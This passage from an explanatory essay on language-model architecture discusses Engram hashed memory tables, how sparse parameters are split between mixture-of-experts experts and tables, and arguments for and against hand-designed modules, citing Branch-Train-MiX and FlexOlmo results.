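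The tables can't have a separate entry for every phrase, since 100,000 different tokens make ten billion possible pairs. Some phrases have to share an address. Using several hash functions makes this less harmful, because two phrases that collide in one table will rarely collide in the others. If two tables had a million addresses each, the chance of two given phrases colliding in both would be one in a trillion.

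The comparison in the third step also helps when a phrase has two meanings. The module turns the retrieved numbers into a key $k$ and a value $v$, and multiplies the value by

$$g = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\hat{h}\cdot\hat{k}}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

where $\hat{h}$ and $\hat{k}$ are the hidden state and the key after rescaling, and $d$ is their length. Suppose the last two tokens are "milky way". In an article about galaxies, the expression in brackets might be 3, and the module would use 95% of the value. In a review of a café that serves coffee "in a milky way", it might be −3, and the module would use only 5%.

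Looking up a phrase takes almost no arithmetic however large the tables are, so Engram is another form of sparsity. Cheng and colleagues asked how to divide a fixed number of idle parameters, those that a token doesn't use, between experts and tables. They held the total parameters, active parameters and training procedure constant. Their larger test models had 9.9 billion parameters, about a tenth of them active.

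The loss fell from 1.7248 with all the idle parameters in experts to 1.7109 with about 80% in experts and 20% in tables. The best share for experts was 75–80% at both model sizes tested, and even a model with only 40% in experts, which had 43 experts instead of 99, did about as well as the pure MoE. Adding more experts was therefore not the best use of sparsity in these tests.

They then compared two models with 27 billion parameters and equal compute. The model with Engram scored 3.4 points higher on MMLU, 5.0 on BBH and 3.0 on HumanEval. It also scored 97.0 on a test of finding several facts in a long text, compared with 84.2 for the model without Engram. The researchers had expected a memory module to help mainly with knowledge, and were surprised that reasoning improved more. Their explanation is that the early layers no longer have to assemble stock phrases, so they can begin more complex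 processing sooner.

Engram also suits the hardware because its table addresses depend only on the tokens, so a server can fetch the entries from ordinary memory in advance. An MoE router, by contrast, can't choose experts until it has the hidden state. With a table of 100 billion parameters stored in ordinary memory, the model ran less than 3% slower.

This is a strong case for a limited kind of engineering. People chose the module's role and used experiments to set its size, and training filled the tables. Sutton's bitter lesson is a weak objection to this design because the tables contain no human theory of how knowledge divides. But nobody can remove medicine as a separate module, because medical terms share the tables with every other kind of phrase.

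### Are designed modules necessary?

Some researchers make the stronger claim that human-like intelligence needs modules with distinct functions. In 2022 the computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed such an architecture in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. It has separate modules for perception, predicting the world, judging how bad a situation is, short-term memory and choosing actions, plus one that configures the others for the task at hand. The modules would learn much of their content, but people would define their roles and build in some of the system's basic drives. LeCun supports the design with argument, not with a comparison to a model that lacks these divisions.

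*Procedural Memory Is Not All You Need* (2025) goes further and states that "true autonomy requires a modular architecture", with components such as a store of structured knowledge that developers can upgrade separately. Separate upgrades would be useful, as FlexOlmo shows for domain knowledge, but that doesn't show that autonomy requires modularity.

Salatiello (2026) makes a more theoretical argument in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*. It starts from the No Free Lunch theorem, under which no learning method is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. Suppose a learner sees yes-or-no labels for three objects and has to guess the label of a fourth. If every possible labelling is equally likely, the fourth label is "yes" half the time whatever the first three were, so no method can beat a coin toss. Salatiello concludes that built-in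 assumptions have to suit particular problems, and that researchers should build specialised modules instead of one general architecture.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem alone. A set of modules with a router is also a single learning method, so the theorem applies to it too. The problems people care about are also a small, orderly subset of all possible problems. A general method can do well on most of them if they share enough structure, as texts on different subjects clearly do.

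Salatiello also points to the brain, which is modular and uses far less energy. Training GPT-3 took an estimated 1,287 megawatt-hours, about 400 times what a human brain uses in 18 years. But brains differ from language models in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference in energy use comes from modularity. The paper's recommendation is milder than its title. Salatiello writes that modularity "might serve as a core design principle", and counts structures that arise in training as examples of it.

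People designing modules can draw their list of functions from neuroscience, as AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) did in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, a proposal for modular reasoning with brain-like specialisation. The rival view, in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), is that such an organisation can arise in language models without being designed. A fair test would be to train a brain-inspired model and an ordinary one on the same data, remove from each the part responsible for a function such as social reasoning, and compare the damage to other functions.

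The results so far don't support the claim that hand-designed modules are necessary. Google moved from specialised systems to one general model for Olympiad mathematics, and FlexOlmo scored lower than a model trained jointly on all the data. Hand-designed modules did best on the artificial tasks of Mittal and colleagues, but the researchers already knew the true rules behind those tasks.

### The price of a fixed boundary

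People who design modules have to guess how to divide the work, and in Branch-Train-MiX the labels "mathematics" and "code" fit the training data but poorly described what the experts ended up doing. The copy trained on mathematics also became much better at programming, and its HumanEval score rose from 12.8 to 25.0. After the experts were combined, the router sent many school maths problems to the code expert and the original model. The code expert hardly ran without load balancing, but load balancing made it the busiest expert for both code and mathematics.

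Module boundaries are also hard to change later. Sukhbaatar and colleagues cut each domain's feed-forward layers into pieces and built new experts that each contained a piece from every domain. After the same amount of joint training, the model averaged 22.2 on five tests, compared with 34.7 for the original division. A developer who discovers that biology and chemistry should have been one module may have to retrain them.

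Sorting training text into modules by topic also requires labels. Wikipedia has a ready-made topic classifier, but most training text does not, and dangerous knowledge is harder to recognise than biology in general. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that caught 98% of the relevant texts, but only 44% of the texts it flagged were actually hazardous. A developer who steered all the flagged texts into a module and then removed it would delete more harmless knowledge than harmful. Absorption helps with hazardous texts that the classifier misses, but not with harmless texts that it flags. EMO needs no labels, so it avoids this problem.

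Separately trained experts can also take a lot of computation to run. FlexOlmo's eight-expert model uses 54% of its parameters for each token (20 billion of 37 billion), while the large MoE models on the market use 5–6%. The experts that data owners train for FlexOlmo are large, whereas ordinary MoEs save computation by using many small ones. Shi and colleagues also built a smaller version with three experts and the same training compute as the dense model OLMo-2 7B. It scored 52.8 on average, compared with 49.8 for OLMo-2 7B, but needed 2.5 times as much computation to answer a question.

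Commercial developers have so far had an easier time with modules defined by role than with modules defined by domain. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has a shared expert that its designers chose to run on every token. Training determines what this expert learns, so it needs no labels and imposes no division between subjects. Dean was still looking for evidence for modules divided by domain in early 2025.
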